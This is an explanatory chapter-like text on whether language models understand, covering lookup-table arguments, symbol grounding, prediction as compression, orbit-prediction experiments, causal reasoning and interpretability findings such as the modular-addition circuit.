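With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Most are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible conversations. Block's estimate for an hour's conversation assumes 100 sentences and 10¹⁵ meaningful choices for each.

| quantity | approximate size |
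|---|---|
| sensible conversations in an hour (Block) | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |
| all sequences of 100 tokens | 10⁴⁷⁰ |
| sequences of 100 tokens, ten choices for each | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| atoms in the observable universe | 10⁸⁰ |
| bits in a trillion 16-bit parameters | 1.6 × 10¹³ |

Block also describes a machine that stores the conversations as a tree, so that conversations with the same beginning share a branch. This saves a lot of space, but each turn still multiplies the number of branches by the number of remarks the judge could make.

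Nobody could build the full table, because the universe is too small to hold it, but Block needs only its logical possibility, because he is attacking a definition. If intelligence were the capacity to respond sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a triangle with four sides. We can describe Block's machine without contradicting ourselves, so the definition is wrong.

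For a real language model, however, the size matters. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of 16 bits each. Even if it could store a whole conversation in one bit, it would have room for fewer than one in 10⁸⁶ of the 10¹⁰⁰ sensible conversations. If it responds well to more than a minute fraction of them, it can't be retrieving most of its answers from storage. It has to compute them from something much shorter than the list, which is possible only because good answers have regularities.

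This counts against reading "stochastic parrot" as a system that only repeats stored sentences. Such a system would be a small lookup table, and it would soon run out of suitable answers. But in a 2021 paper, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues used the phrase for a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training text, using information about how they combine but without reference to meaning. A stochastic parrot can therefore make new combinations, which takes far less memory than storing them all. A model can be much too small to store its answers and still fit the 2021 description.

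Some ways of computing answers are also very crude. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it found the word "father" and asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It didn't understand families, but Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block suggests that a machine with some stored conversations and a collection of such tricks might do as well as most people in a Turing test, since people get bored and misread questions.

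Block also imagines a machine that calculates the paths of all the particles in your body to find out what you would type. It solves the same equations over and over, so it doesn't need a table that grows with the conversation. He thinks this machine arguably isn't intelligent either, though he admits his argument is incomplete. This case is much less clear than that of the lookup table, because the calculation would track every process in your brain.

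We can infer from a language model's size that it isn't a lookup table, but not whether it uses crude tricks or something closer to EQUATION, the program that computes falling distances from a formula. To find out, we need evidence from inside the model and from its performance on new problems.

### The octopus and the dictionary

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict how one of the speakers will reply. It then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place.

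The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has made, it can reply with the sort of praise that followed earlier good news. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't invent a useful answer.

Bender and Koller argue that a model can't learn meaning from text alone, however much text it has. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains only the expressions. Their argument threatens any account of understanding that requires a system to have learned from more than text.

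Unlike Searle's room and Block's machine, the octopus eventually fails to give the right answers. Current chatbots easily pass the test it fails, since they can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Their success shows that a model can learn far more useful things from text than the story suggests. It doesn't refute the story, because the octopus had only two people's messages, while a chatbot's training data include many discussions of bears. Bender and Koller can still say that the advice has meaning only for the person who reads it, but their argument is then the same as Searle's, that right answers are not enough for understanding.

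Stevan Harnad described the underlying difficulty in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. He asked how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, and not only for the people who interpret its output. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese would face the same problem, because each definition would lead only to more symbols they didn't understand.

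His solution was to connect some basic symbols to the senses and build the others from them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra the first time they see one. So not every word needs its own connection to the world. The dispute about language models is whether any words need a direct connection, and whether human writers' connections can take its place.

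### Meaning from relations among concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that a word can have meaning without a referent. We know what "unicorn" means although there are no unicorns. On their view, much of a concept's meaning comes from its role, that is, its relations to other concepts. A unicorn is like a horse, has one horn and appears in legends. Someone who knows enough of these relations can use the word correctly and draw conclusions from it.

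Text contains a lot of information about such relations. Linguists have long held that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) calls this idea the distributional hypothesis and connects it with the vectors that language models use. Piantadosi and Hill think a model has captured an important part of meaning if its internal states are related to one another roughly as our concepts are. They argue that we can find out whether this is so only by studying how those states are related, because we can't infer it from the model's architecture and training goal.

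Piantadosi and Hill's answer is a good one to the dictionary example, in which someone goes from one definition to the next without building up a structure of concepts. A model that has built such a structure can do more than look up definitions. Their answer fits a model-based account well, but it may not satisfy someone who thinks words have to be about particular things.

In a mirror image of our entire world, people would write the same texts as we do, letter for letter, including the sentence "Most people's hearts are slightly to the left." But their word "left" would refer to the side we call right. Models trained in the same way on the two worlds' texts would be identical, so nothing inside either model could determine which side its word "left" refers to.

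The models' histories could determine which side "left" refers to. One model was trained on text by people who used "left" for our left, and the other on text by people who used it for the opposite side. If, as some philosophers think, reference can pass from writers to a model, the word refers to different sides in the two models even though their parameters are the same. On this view, relations explain how a model can use words correctly, and history explains what the words are about. Bender and Koller's argument works only if reference can't pass to a model in this way.

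### What images and actions change

Training on images can teach a model relations that people rarely write down. Keller and Eisenmann describe a psychological test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. In 2023, Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. Later researchers found that many of the errors on Ullman's altered tests went away when the text spelled out such consequences, for example that the person could see what was in the bag. The models seemed to have more trouble with transparent bags than with beliefs. Someone who has seen such bags doesn't need to be told that the contents are visible, and a model might learn this from pictures.

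Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply to a model trained on both pictures and words, because its training data contain more than linguistic form. Searle's argument still applies, because the model receives a picture as a series of tokens, just as Searle receives characters from the robot's camera. Pictures also don't settle which side "left" refers to. The mirror world's cameras and computers would be mirror images of ours, so its picture files would contain the same numbers.

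A system that can act also gets information from the results of its actions. A robot that reaches for a cup and misses gets information about where the cup is, not just about how people describe cups. Some models trained only on text and code have a similar connection to programs themselves, because their reward can depend on what the code they write does when it runs. If understanding requires contact with its subject, there is a stronger case that such a model understands programs than that it understands strawberries.

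### Hoel's argument about consciousness

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel also compares language models with lookup tables, but his conclusion is about consciousness, not understanding. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), he starts from how scientists test theories of consciousness. They compare what a theory predicts from a system's internal workings with what they infer from the system's behaviour, such as a person's report of having seen a flash.

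Suppose we replace a system with another that behaves in the same way but works differently. There are two possibilities:

- The theory's predictions change. The behaviour hasn't changed, so the theory now disagrees with the evidence across the board. Hoel counts it as falsified.
- The theory's predictions can't change, because they depend only on behaviour. Predictions and evidence then always agree, so no experiment could count against the theory. Hoel calls such a theory trivial.

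Hoel then considers a language model with fixed parameters. By the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network with one hidden layer could give practically the same outputs, and so could a lookup table. Hoel thinks that only a trivial theory could count the table as conscious. If a theory counted the language model as conscious but not the table, swapping one for the other would falsify it. So no testable, non-trivial theory implies that the model is conscious. Hoel assumes that some theory of this kind is true, and concludes that the model isn't conscious.

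Hoel thinks the same argument need not rule out consciousness in people, because they learn continually. A fixed table always gives the same response to the same input, so it can't replace a system that changes with each experience. A chatbot seems to learn during a conversation because the program around it feeds the whole conversation back into the function, which stays fixed. Hoel limits his disproof to "baseline" models in use, such as the original GPT-4, and doesn't rule out consciousness during training. He proposes continual learning as a necessary condition for consciousness, not a sufficient one.

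An online reply, *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, objects that the proof assumes that two major theories are false: illusionism, which holds that consciousness as we usually conceive of it is an illusion, and interactionist dualism, which holds that a non-physical mind affects the body. Illusionism is less of a problem for the proof's conclusion, because if nobody is conscious in the usual sense, language models aren't either. A follow-up, *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, adds that Hoel never defines consciousness.

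*Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* objects that even a vastly more advanced civilisation couldn't build a true lookup table of the necessary size. Hoel says there are known mathematical methods for constructing the replacements, and that this might even be practical for a small enough language model. For a large model, the size of the table supports the objection. Block could ignore the table's size because he was attacking a definition, but it is less clear that Hoel can, since his argument is about what would happen when scientists tested a theory.

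The assumption that some testable theory of consciousness must be true is also doubtful. A system might be conscious even if no experiment could establish it. Hoel acknowledges that without this assumption, he has shown only that no non-trivial theory is available on which language models are conscious. Babic and Wilson argue more cautiously that we can't now establish whether an AI system is conscious and probably won't be able to in the foreseeable future.

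Hoel's argument applies to understanding only if we add the experience requirement. An ability-based account would be trivial in his sense, because it makes understanding depend only on what a system can do. That isn't a defect if we use "understanding" to mean an ability, since we can still discover whether a particular system has it. Replacing a lookup table with a formula that gives the same answers wouldn't falsify a model-based account either, because that account also treats a system's internal workings as evidence of understanding.

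## Does predicting well require a model of laws and causes?

Accurate prediction doesn't always require a theory. Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses with arithmetic, and in a recent experiment a transformer predicted the paths of planets with no sign of having learned the law of gravity. But some predictions, such as the name of the culprit in a detective story, seem too complicated to make without following what is going on. Predicting what happens when we interfere with something is also a different task from predicting what it does on its own.

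### Forecasting without a theory

In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that forecasting and understanding are different achievements. His example was the Babylonians, who could forecast a good deal about the sky but explain very little of it. The early Greek philosophers of Ionia had bold ideas about what the heavenly bodies were, but could forecast almost nothing.

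People can forecast eclipses using only old records. Eclipses recur in a cycle of 223 lunar months, which is about 6,585⅓ days, or 18 years. Anyone who knows this can look up the eclipses of 18 years ago and expect similar ones now. The forecast works just as well for someone who doesn't know about orbits. The cycle exists because an eclipse requires a new or full Moon close to the plane of the Earth's orbit. The Moon crosses that plane in the same direction every 27.21 days, and 242 of these intervals last almost exactly as long as 223 lunar months.

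The method has a weakness that only a theory explains. During the extra third of a day, the Earth turns a third of the way round, so a solar eclipse visible from Babylon usually falls on another part of the world one cycle later. SolarWatch's *How Babylonians Learned to Predict Eclipses* notes that the Babylonians could warn that an eclipse was likely, but couldn't reliably predict what a solar eclipse would look like from a particular city.

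They also had more elaborate methods, such as the "zigzag function", which changes at a constant rate between fixed upper and lower bounds (book review, *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, 2005). If the bounds are 10 and 16 and the step is 2.5, the values start at 10, 12.5 and 15. The next step would reach 17.5, which is 1.5 above the upper bound, so the value is instead set 1.5 below it, at 14.5, and then falls to 12. Columns of such numbers tracked the Moon and planets well. Rochberg (2018) thinks it is difficult to call these schemes models in the modern sense, because it isn't clear that they describe anything in the sky.

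The linguist Noam Chomsky made a related complaint about statistical models of language at a symposium in 2011. He said the field had a novel notion of success, which "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". He thinks science should look for explanatory principles, and has compared mere observation to collecting butterflies.

Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, replies that even Newton's law of gravity is a trained model. The force between two masses is

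F = G m₁m₂/r²

and scientists estimate the constant G from experiments with random errors. Norvig therefore takes Chomsky's real target to be models with enormous numbers of parameters, which nobody can read. He agrees that they are hard to make sense of, and that success in engineering is evidence for a scientific model but not proof. But he thinks that language is too messy for simple rules. In a trillion words of English text, "cie" turned out to be almost three times as common as "cei". The spelling rule "I before E except after C" is right 75% of the time, and "I before E" by itself is right 79% of the time. A large table of letter sequences would do much better, though Norvig admits that it would give little insight into how spelling works.

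Statistics can also capture more than Chomsky expected. In the 1950s he argued that probabilities couldn't explain why "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse are not, since English speakers had never encountered either sentence. Norvig trained a crude word model on books published between 1800 and 1954, and it gave the grammatical sentence a probability about 10,000 times higher.

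Norvig also compares a formula for the number of handshakes among n judges, n(n − 1)/2, with a table of the answers for courts of up to nine. As with EQUATION and LOOK-UP, only the formula works for a new case, such as a court of ten.

Chomsky and Norvig are mainly arguing about whether scientists learn anything from a statistical model. A model could contain the principles of grammar in a form that no linguist can read, so the fact that linguists can't read it doesn't show that it has only catalogued examples.

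### The culprit's name

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a well-known argument in 2023 that predicting text well does require understanding it. He gave the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues, in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. To predict that name well, he argued, a model has to understand the novel.

Antikythera's *Transformers*, a chapter on language models, makes the same argument with a single sentence, in which someone drops a bowling ball on a violin and has to get "it" repaired. A Spanish translation must end in "repararlo" if "it" is the violin and "repararla" if it is the ball. Grammar doesn't determine which object "it" refers to, so a model that predicts the Spanish correctly seems to need some knowledge of balls and violins. *Transformers* concludes that predicting the next word well in general requires learning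 everything.

This sentence has an easier solution. People write about repairing violins much more often than about repairing bowling balls, so a model that only counted words would choose the violin, even if the violin had fallen on the ball. In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that makes this shortcut harder. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. Language models had beaten the test by 2019, and people then disagreed about whether the models understood the sentences or the test was flawed.

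A detective novel also has shortcuts. If the novel is famous, the training data probably include discussions of its ending. For a new novel with four suspects, a model might use the rule that the least suspicious character did it. To see how much this rule would improve the model's predictions, we need a way to measure predictions in bits.

### Prediction as compression

Suppose a text uses only three words, A, B and C, with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼. We can write A as 0, B as 10 and C as 11. None of these codes is the beginning of another, so the reader can always tell where a word ends. The average length is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits per word. A word with probability p takes

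−log₂ p

bits, which is one bit for A and two for B or C.

Most probabilities aren't powers of ½, but arithmetic coding gets almost the same result for whole texts. It assigns each possible text its own interval between 0 and 1, with a length equal to the text's probability p. The sender transmits a binary fraction that lies inside the interval for the actual text. Identifying the interval takes about −log₂ p binary digits, so less probable texts need more. The receiver runs the same language model to find out which text the fraction belongs to.

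This code length is the language model's loss in different units. When "floor" had a probability of 0.245, its loss was −ln 0.245, or 1.41. Dividing by ln 2 gives 2.03 bits. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text. A model with the wrong probabilities makes the code longer than necessary. If the real probabilities of A, B and C are ¼, ¼ and ½, the code above takes 1.75 bits per word on average, although 1.5 would be enough. The difference of 0.25 bits is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

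We can compare three ways of predicting the murderer. In this example, picking the least suspicious character is right in 60% of novels, and reading the clues carefully is right in 97%. Each method gives its chosen suspect a probability equal to its accuracy and divides the rest equally among the other suspects.

| method | average cost of the culprit's name, in bits |
|---|---|
| equal probability for all four suspects | 2.00 |
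| the least suspicious character did it | 1.60 |
| following the clues | 0.24 |

The shortcut gets less than a quarter of the possible improvement, so a very low loss on this one word, averaged over many new novels, would be good evidence that a model's predictions depend on the clues.

We can prove that an ideal predictor can't ignore any feature of a text that affects what comes next, because the lowest possible average loss requires the true probabilities in every context. For example, two mystery novels might be identical until the last word, which names the culprit, except for a clue on page 40 that changes who did it. The true probabilities for the last word then differ, so the ideal predictor must give different outputs.

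However, the proof concerns only outputs. A lookup table with the true probabilities for every context would also be an ideal predictor, and so would Block's list of conversations if we added probabilities. An ideal predictor of text predicts what people write, including their mistakes, and it can leave out anything that never affects the text.

Real models aren't ideal, and one with a small average error can still predict a few important words badly. If a model is within 0.01 bits per token of the ideal, its total excess over a detective novel of 100,000 tokens can be up to 1,000 bits. Giving the real murderer a probability of only 1% adds less than seven bits. A model that couldn't follow plots would predict many other words worse too, but the average alone doesn't show which words a model predicts badly.

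We also can't infer from good compression which regularities a model has found. The 18-year cycle compresses eclipse records very well, and so does Newton's theory. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* adds that people need short theories because a theory has to fit in someone's head. A large network has room for many separate rules, so it has less need to find one law that covers them all.

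### A transformer that predicts planets

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with orbits. They wanted to know whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would stop at Kepler's ellipses or get as far as Newton's force. Such a transformer would have a world model, an internal structure that mirrors how the parts of its subject depend on one another. (As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, people also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and much else.)

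The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week in half of them and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so one token covers about two million kilometres. Then they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions account for, so a perfect score is 1. The transformer could also accurately generate long stretches of an orbit.

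To test whether the same transformer had learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the force on a planet at each point of its path. For our solar system, they gave it the true forces at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. A simple method that also received the true masses, positions and velocities predicted the forces well from the same number of examples.

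Vafa and colleagues then repeated the test with the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. The path of a light planet isn't enough to determine the force on it, because a planet twice as heavy feels twice the force but follows the same orbit. They therefore also provided the force at two points of every test orbit. The masses stay the same along an orbit, so the force changes only with distance. If the force is 4 units at some distance, Newton's law gives 1 unit at twice that distance, whatever the masses are.

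To see what law the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems.

| sample | formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| true law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

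Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. When given the oracle's predictions, the same search found Newton's law every time. The strange formulas show that the transformer's predictions followed no consistent law of gravity. They aren't evidence that the transformer used those formulas, since symbolic regression returns a formula for any numbers it is given.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a broader test, with a similar result. They trained copies of the transformer on 100 small tasks in which the answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits where these quantities were very different, and different answers for orbits where they were similar. The results were no better for systems of two bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. They conclude that the transformer relied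 on separate rules of thumb for different tasks.

The model may not have needed Newton's laws because the simulated planets don't attract one another, so each one follows an exact ellipse. Predicting a planet's next position requires knowing the shape of the ellipse and the planet's speed along it, but not the force acting on the planet.

### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the tokens. Tokens 3,500 and 3,501 stand for neighbouring positions, but a transformer starts with unrelated vectors for them and has to learn that they are close. Using the parameters that Vafa's group had published, they fitted a linear regression from the learned vectors to the true coordinates. Its R² was 0.86, so the transformer had learned the positions only roughly. Without accurate distances, it had little chance of computing a force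 that depends on them.

They then trained new transformers that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers and minimised squared error, so the task became regression in the narrow sense as well. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training fixed this, and the new transformers predicted better than ones that used tokens.

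With 100 earlier positions as input, they still didn't learn Newton's law. Liu and colleagues found that linear regressions on the network's internal values could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force only roughly. They then cut the input to the two latest positions. If r₀ and r₁ are those positions, a is the acceleration and Δt is the time between them, the next position is approximately

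r₂ = 2r₁ − r₀ + a(Δt)²

Two points aren't enough to fit an ellipse directly, but they are enough for this formula if the network can compute the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The force was now the easier quantity to recover.

| positions in the input | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The transformer that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. So in this case, training only for accurate prediction would favour Kepler's method over Newton's. Kepler's laws are also real laws, and a network that uses them has found more than the Babylonians did. But an ellipse fitted to a spacecraft's past positions can't predict its path after an engine burn, whereas Newton's law can if we know the thrust.

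The experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can represent gravitational force, though in a simpler setting than the one Vafa's group used. Every orbit had the same central mass. If the mass had varied, two positions wouldn't have been enough to work out the acceleration. Liu and colleagues chose two positions as the input because they knew the form of Newton's equations, and they knew which quantities to look for inside the network. They didn't show that a transformer would find the law without such help.

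Language models are trained on physics textbooks as well as descriptions of moving objects, so we can't assume that they share the orbit transformer's weakness. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa gives the example of a language model that correctly explains how to stack a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and some grass so that the marble balances, although that question was presumably not in its training data. He thinks the world models suggested by such answers often fail under closer examination, and a later section covers his test with a map of Manhattan.

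### Why a perfect fit can miss the cause

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a more general objection that applies even when the fit is perfect. He arranges questions on a "ladder of causation". The lowest rung is for questions about what we observe, the middle one for questions about interventions, and the top one for counterfactual questions about what would have happened if something had been different. In *The Book of Why* (2018), he and Dana Mackenzie placed machine learning on the lowest rung because it only fit functions to data.

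Suppose a control panel has two lamps, X and Y, and we can't see the wiring. Each lamp is on half the time, and the two agree 90% of the time, so both are on 45% of the time and both are off 45% of the time. When we see that X is on, the probability that Y is on is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. A regression fitted to enough observations will give this answer, and no predictor can do better.

Suppose we force X on. If the wiring runs from X to Y, then Y comes on with probability 0.9. If it runs from Y to X, forcing X on doesn't affect Y, which is still on half the time. Pearl uses the word "do" to mark probabilities that apply when we set X, as opposed to when we only observe it.

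| wiring | P(Y = 1) when we see X = 1 | P(Y = 1) when we set X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| a hidden circuit causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 |

(In the last case, each lamp could copy the hidden circuit with probability 0.947, since 0.947² + 0.053² ≈ 0.9.)

All three panels produce the same observations, so even an ideal predictor couldn't tell them apart, and more data of the same kind or a larger network won't help. The detective novel is different, because a better predictor of it would have to take more of the plot into account.

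### Experiments in the data

The objection depends on what the data contain. Suppose an engineer sometimes forces X on, and the log records when she did so. We can fit a regression to those cases, and it will predict 0.9 or 0.5 depending on the wiring. Statisticians analyse randomised trials with regressions for the same reason. So Pearl's argument is about functions fitted to passive observations, not all fitted functions.

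Text contains many reports of experiments. People write that a drug worked better than a placebo, or that turning a barometer's needle by hand didn't change the weather. They also write about counterfactuals. For example, if two soldiers in a firing squad always shoot on the captain's signal and either shot is enough to kill, the prisoner would still have died had one soldier held his fire. A model trained on such text has much more evidence about causes than one trained on a table of who shot and who died.

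Pearl has accepted that this matters. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview published by the American Statistical Association, Mackenzie (2023) asked him whether AI was still on the lowest rung. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, an online post about the interview, quotes him as answering that things had changed and the ladder's restrictions no longer held. A commenter on the post takes him to mean that the text a model receives can contain information about interventions. On this reading, Pearl has changed his mind about what language models learn from, but not about his mathematics. This fits Summify's automatic summary of another interview, according to which Pearl said that language models can't derive causes from correlations without additional information. Wu and Yu (2025) likewise argue that Pearl's causal models keep their theoretical value and are still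 worth building into AI systems.

Training on reports of experiments doesn't by itself give a model a grasp of causes. The model might repeat that smoking causes cancer but fail to work out a control panel that nobody has written about. Someone who understands causes would know to press the buttons and watch what happens.

A system that acts can do this. If it forces X on 100 times, Y will light up about 90 times with one kind of wiring and about 50 times with the others, so the results will almost certainly distinguish the first kind from the rest. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks gives models some data like this.

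### What capable agents must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that has to keep making good decisions when the process that produces its data changes. The paper proves that if the agent does nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of such changes, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that process. If its decisions are optimal, the causal model is exact.

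In the lamp example, suppose someone takes control of X and switches it on. The agent then chooses between a prize if Y is on and the same prize with a fixed probability t. It should bet on Y whenever t is below 0.9 if X causes Y, but only when t is below 0.5 if X doesn't. If the agent chooses well at every t, we can infer from its choices what happens when someone sets X. The theorem doesn't explain how an agent gets this information. By Pearl's argument, watching the lamps wouldn't be enough.

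In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that faces a variety of goals instead of changes in its environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current one. The agent has at least two actions, and every state is reachable from every other. The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ doesn't change over time. The world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

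The agent receives goals made of up to n steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. It must succeed with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If p is the true probability of some transition, anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then compute an estimate of p with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to have the agent choose between bets on its own future. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with probability 0.9 and then closes again. We tell the robot either to turn left and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or to turn right and then have it open more than k times. When k = 8, the door has a 0.74 probability of opening more than eight times, so a capable robot turns right. When k = 9, the door has a 0.65 probability of opening at most nine times, so the robot turns left. From this switch between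 8 and 9, we can infer that the door's probability of opening is close to 0.9 without watching the door.

For p = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 when n is 11, 0.045 when n is 101 and 0.014 when n is 1,001. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) on goals of 1,001 steps must contain fairly accurate information, since its error is at most 0.042. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have learned the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about them follows from its choices, even if those choices are perfect.

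They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average if the agent did well on most of the long goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments the agent sees only in part. For agents that choose at random, the extension requires δ to be below ½ and gives less accurate estimates.

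The conclusion is weaker than the phrase "contain world models" suggests. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a world model is encoded in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. A huge lookup table listing the best action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. The agent's success may already count as understanding on an ability-based account, but on a model-based account we would still have to examine the agent's internal workings.

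Transition probabilities also leave out some causes. They describe how the state at one moment affects the next, but they generally don't show which of two things caused the other when both change together within a single step. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with a changed environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

This is consistent with the orbit experiment, because that transformer never chose an action. The theorems apply to a language model working as an agent only as far as it meets their conditions. A coding assistant that completes long tasks in many unfamiliar programs comes closer to meeting them than one that succeeds only on tasks like those in its training. But its environment has far more than 20 states and keeps changing, and nobody has established a value of δ for such an assistant.

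## What do trained networks compute inside?

The theorems about capable agents would also hold for a giant lookup table, so they can't show how a particular network reaches its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study this by examining the numbers inside trained networks. They have found a small network that computes a general rule of arithmetic, and another that tracks a game board it never receives as input. The computations inside large language models are messier. For example, one version of Claude adds two numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit.

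### Probing, intervening and tracing

For each input, every layer of a network computes a list of numbers, called its activations. A probe is a second model that researchers fit to these activations to predict some fact about the input. A linear probe computes w·x + b from the activations x and predicts yes if the result is positive. Liu and colleagues used a similar method to recover the force on a planet from a transformer's internal values.

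A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. The network for |x| in the first section has two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Subtracting the second from the first gives x, so a linear probe can recover the input's sign perfectly. But the network's output is the sum of the two units, which is 3 for inputs of both 3 and −3. Swapping the two units' values flips the probe's prediction but leaves the output unchanged.

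Researchers therefore also change some activations while the network runs and check whether the output changes as their interpretation predicts. Removing a component's contribution is called ablation, and pushing the activations in a chosen direction is called steering. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known case from Anthropic. Researchers found a feature, meaning a direction in the activations, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded most strongly only when the bridge was present, so it wasn't just a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

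A circuit is a set of components that carry out a procedure together. One of the first circuits researchers identified, the induction head, links two attention heads so that the model can repeat a phrase from earlier in the text, as the "Hakuna Matata" example requires. The circuit works equally well on random tokens, so it isn't a stored association between two words.

### Modular addition

Addition modulo 113 gives the remainder after dividing a sum by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which leaves 13. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this addition on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The numbers were arbitrary tokens, so the input carried no information about which ones are close together. Copying the answer of a similar pair doesn't help, because two pairs that share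 one number and differ in the other always have different answers.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

The method that the network had learned works like a clock. To add 5 hours to 9 o'clock, give each hour an angle of 30°. The two angles are 270° and 150°, which add up to 420°, or one full turn plus 60°. That is 2 o'clock. We don't have to divide by 12, because the angle wraps around by itself. If we have the sines and cosines of two angles, we can find those of their sum with two identities:

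cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 270° and 150°, the first gives 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The second gives (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

The network does the same on a circle with 113 positions:

1. The embedding turns each input number n into cos(wn) and sin(wn), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
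2. Attention and the hidden layer combine these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct.
4. The network does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

The number k is how many times the angle goes around the circle as n goes from 0 to 113. With k = 1, neighbouring answers get almost the same score. With a larger k, neighbours are further apart, but some distant answers also score well. Adding several values of k solves both problems, because only the correct answer scores well on all of them. The table shows this for 55 + 71, with equal weight on each k. (The network's own weights vary.)

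| possible answer | score with k = 1 | total for the five values of k |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −1.97 |
| 29 | 0.630 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer has a higher total than 29.

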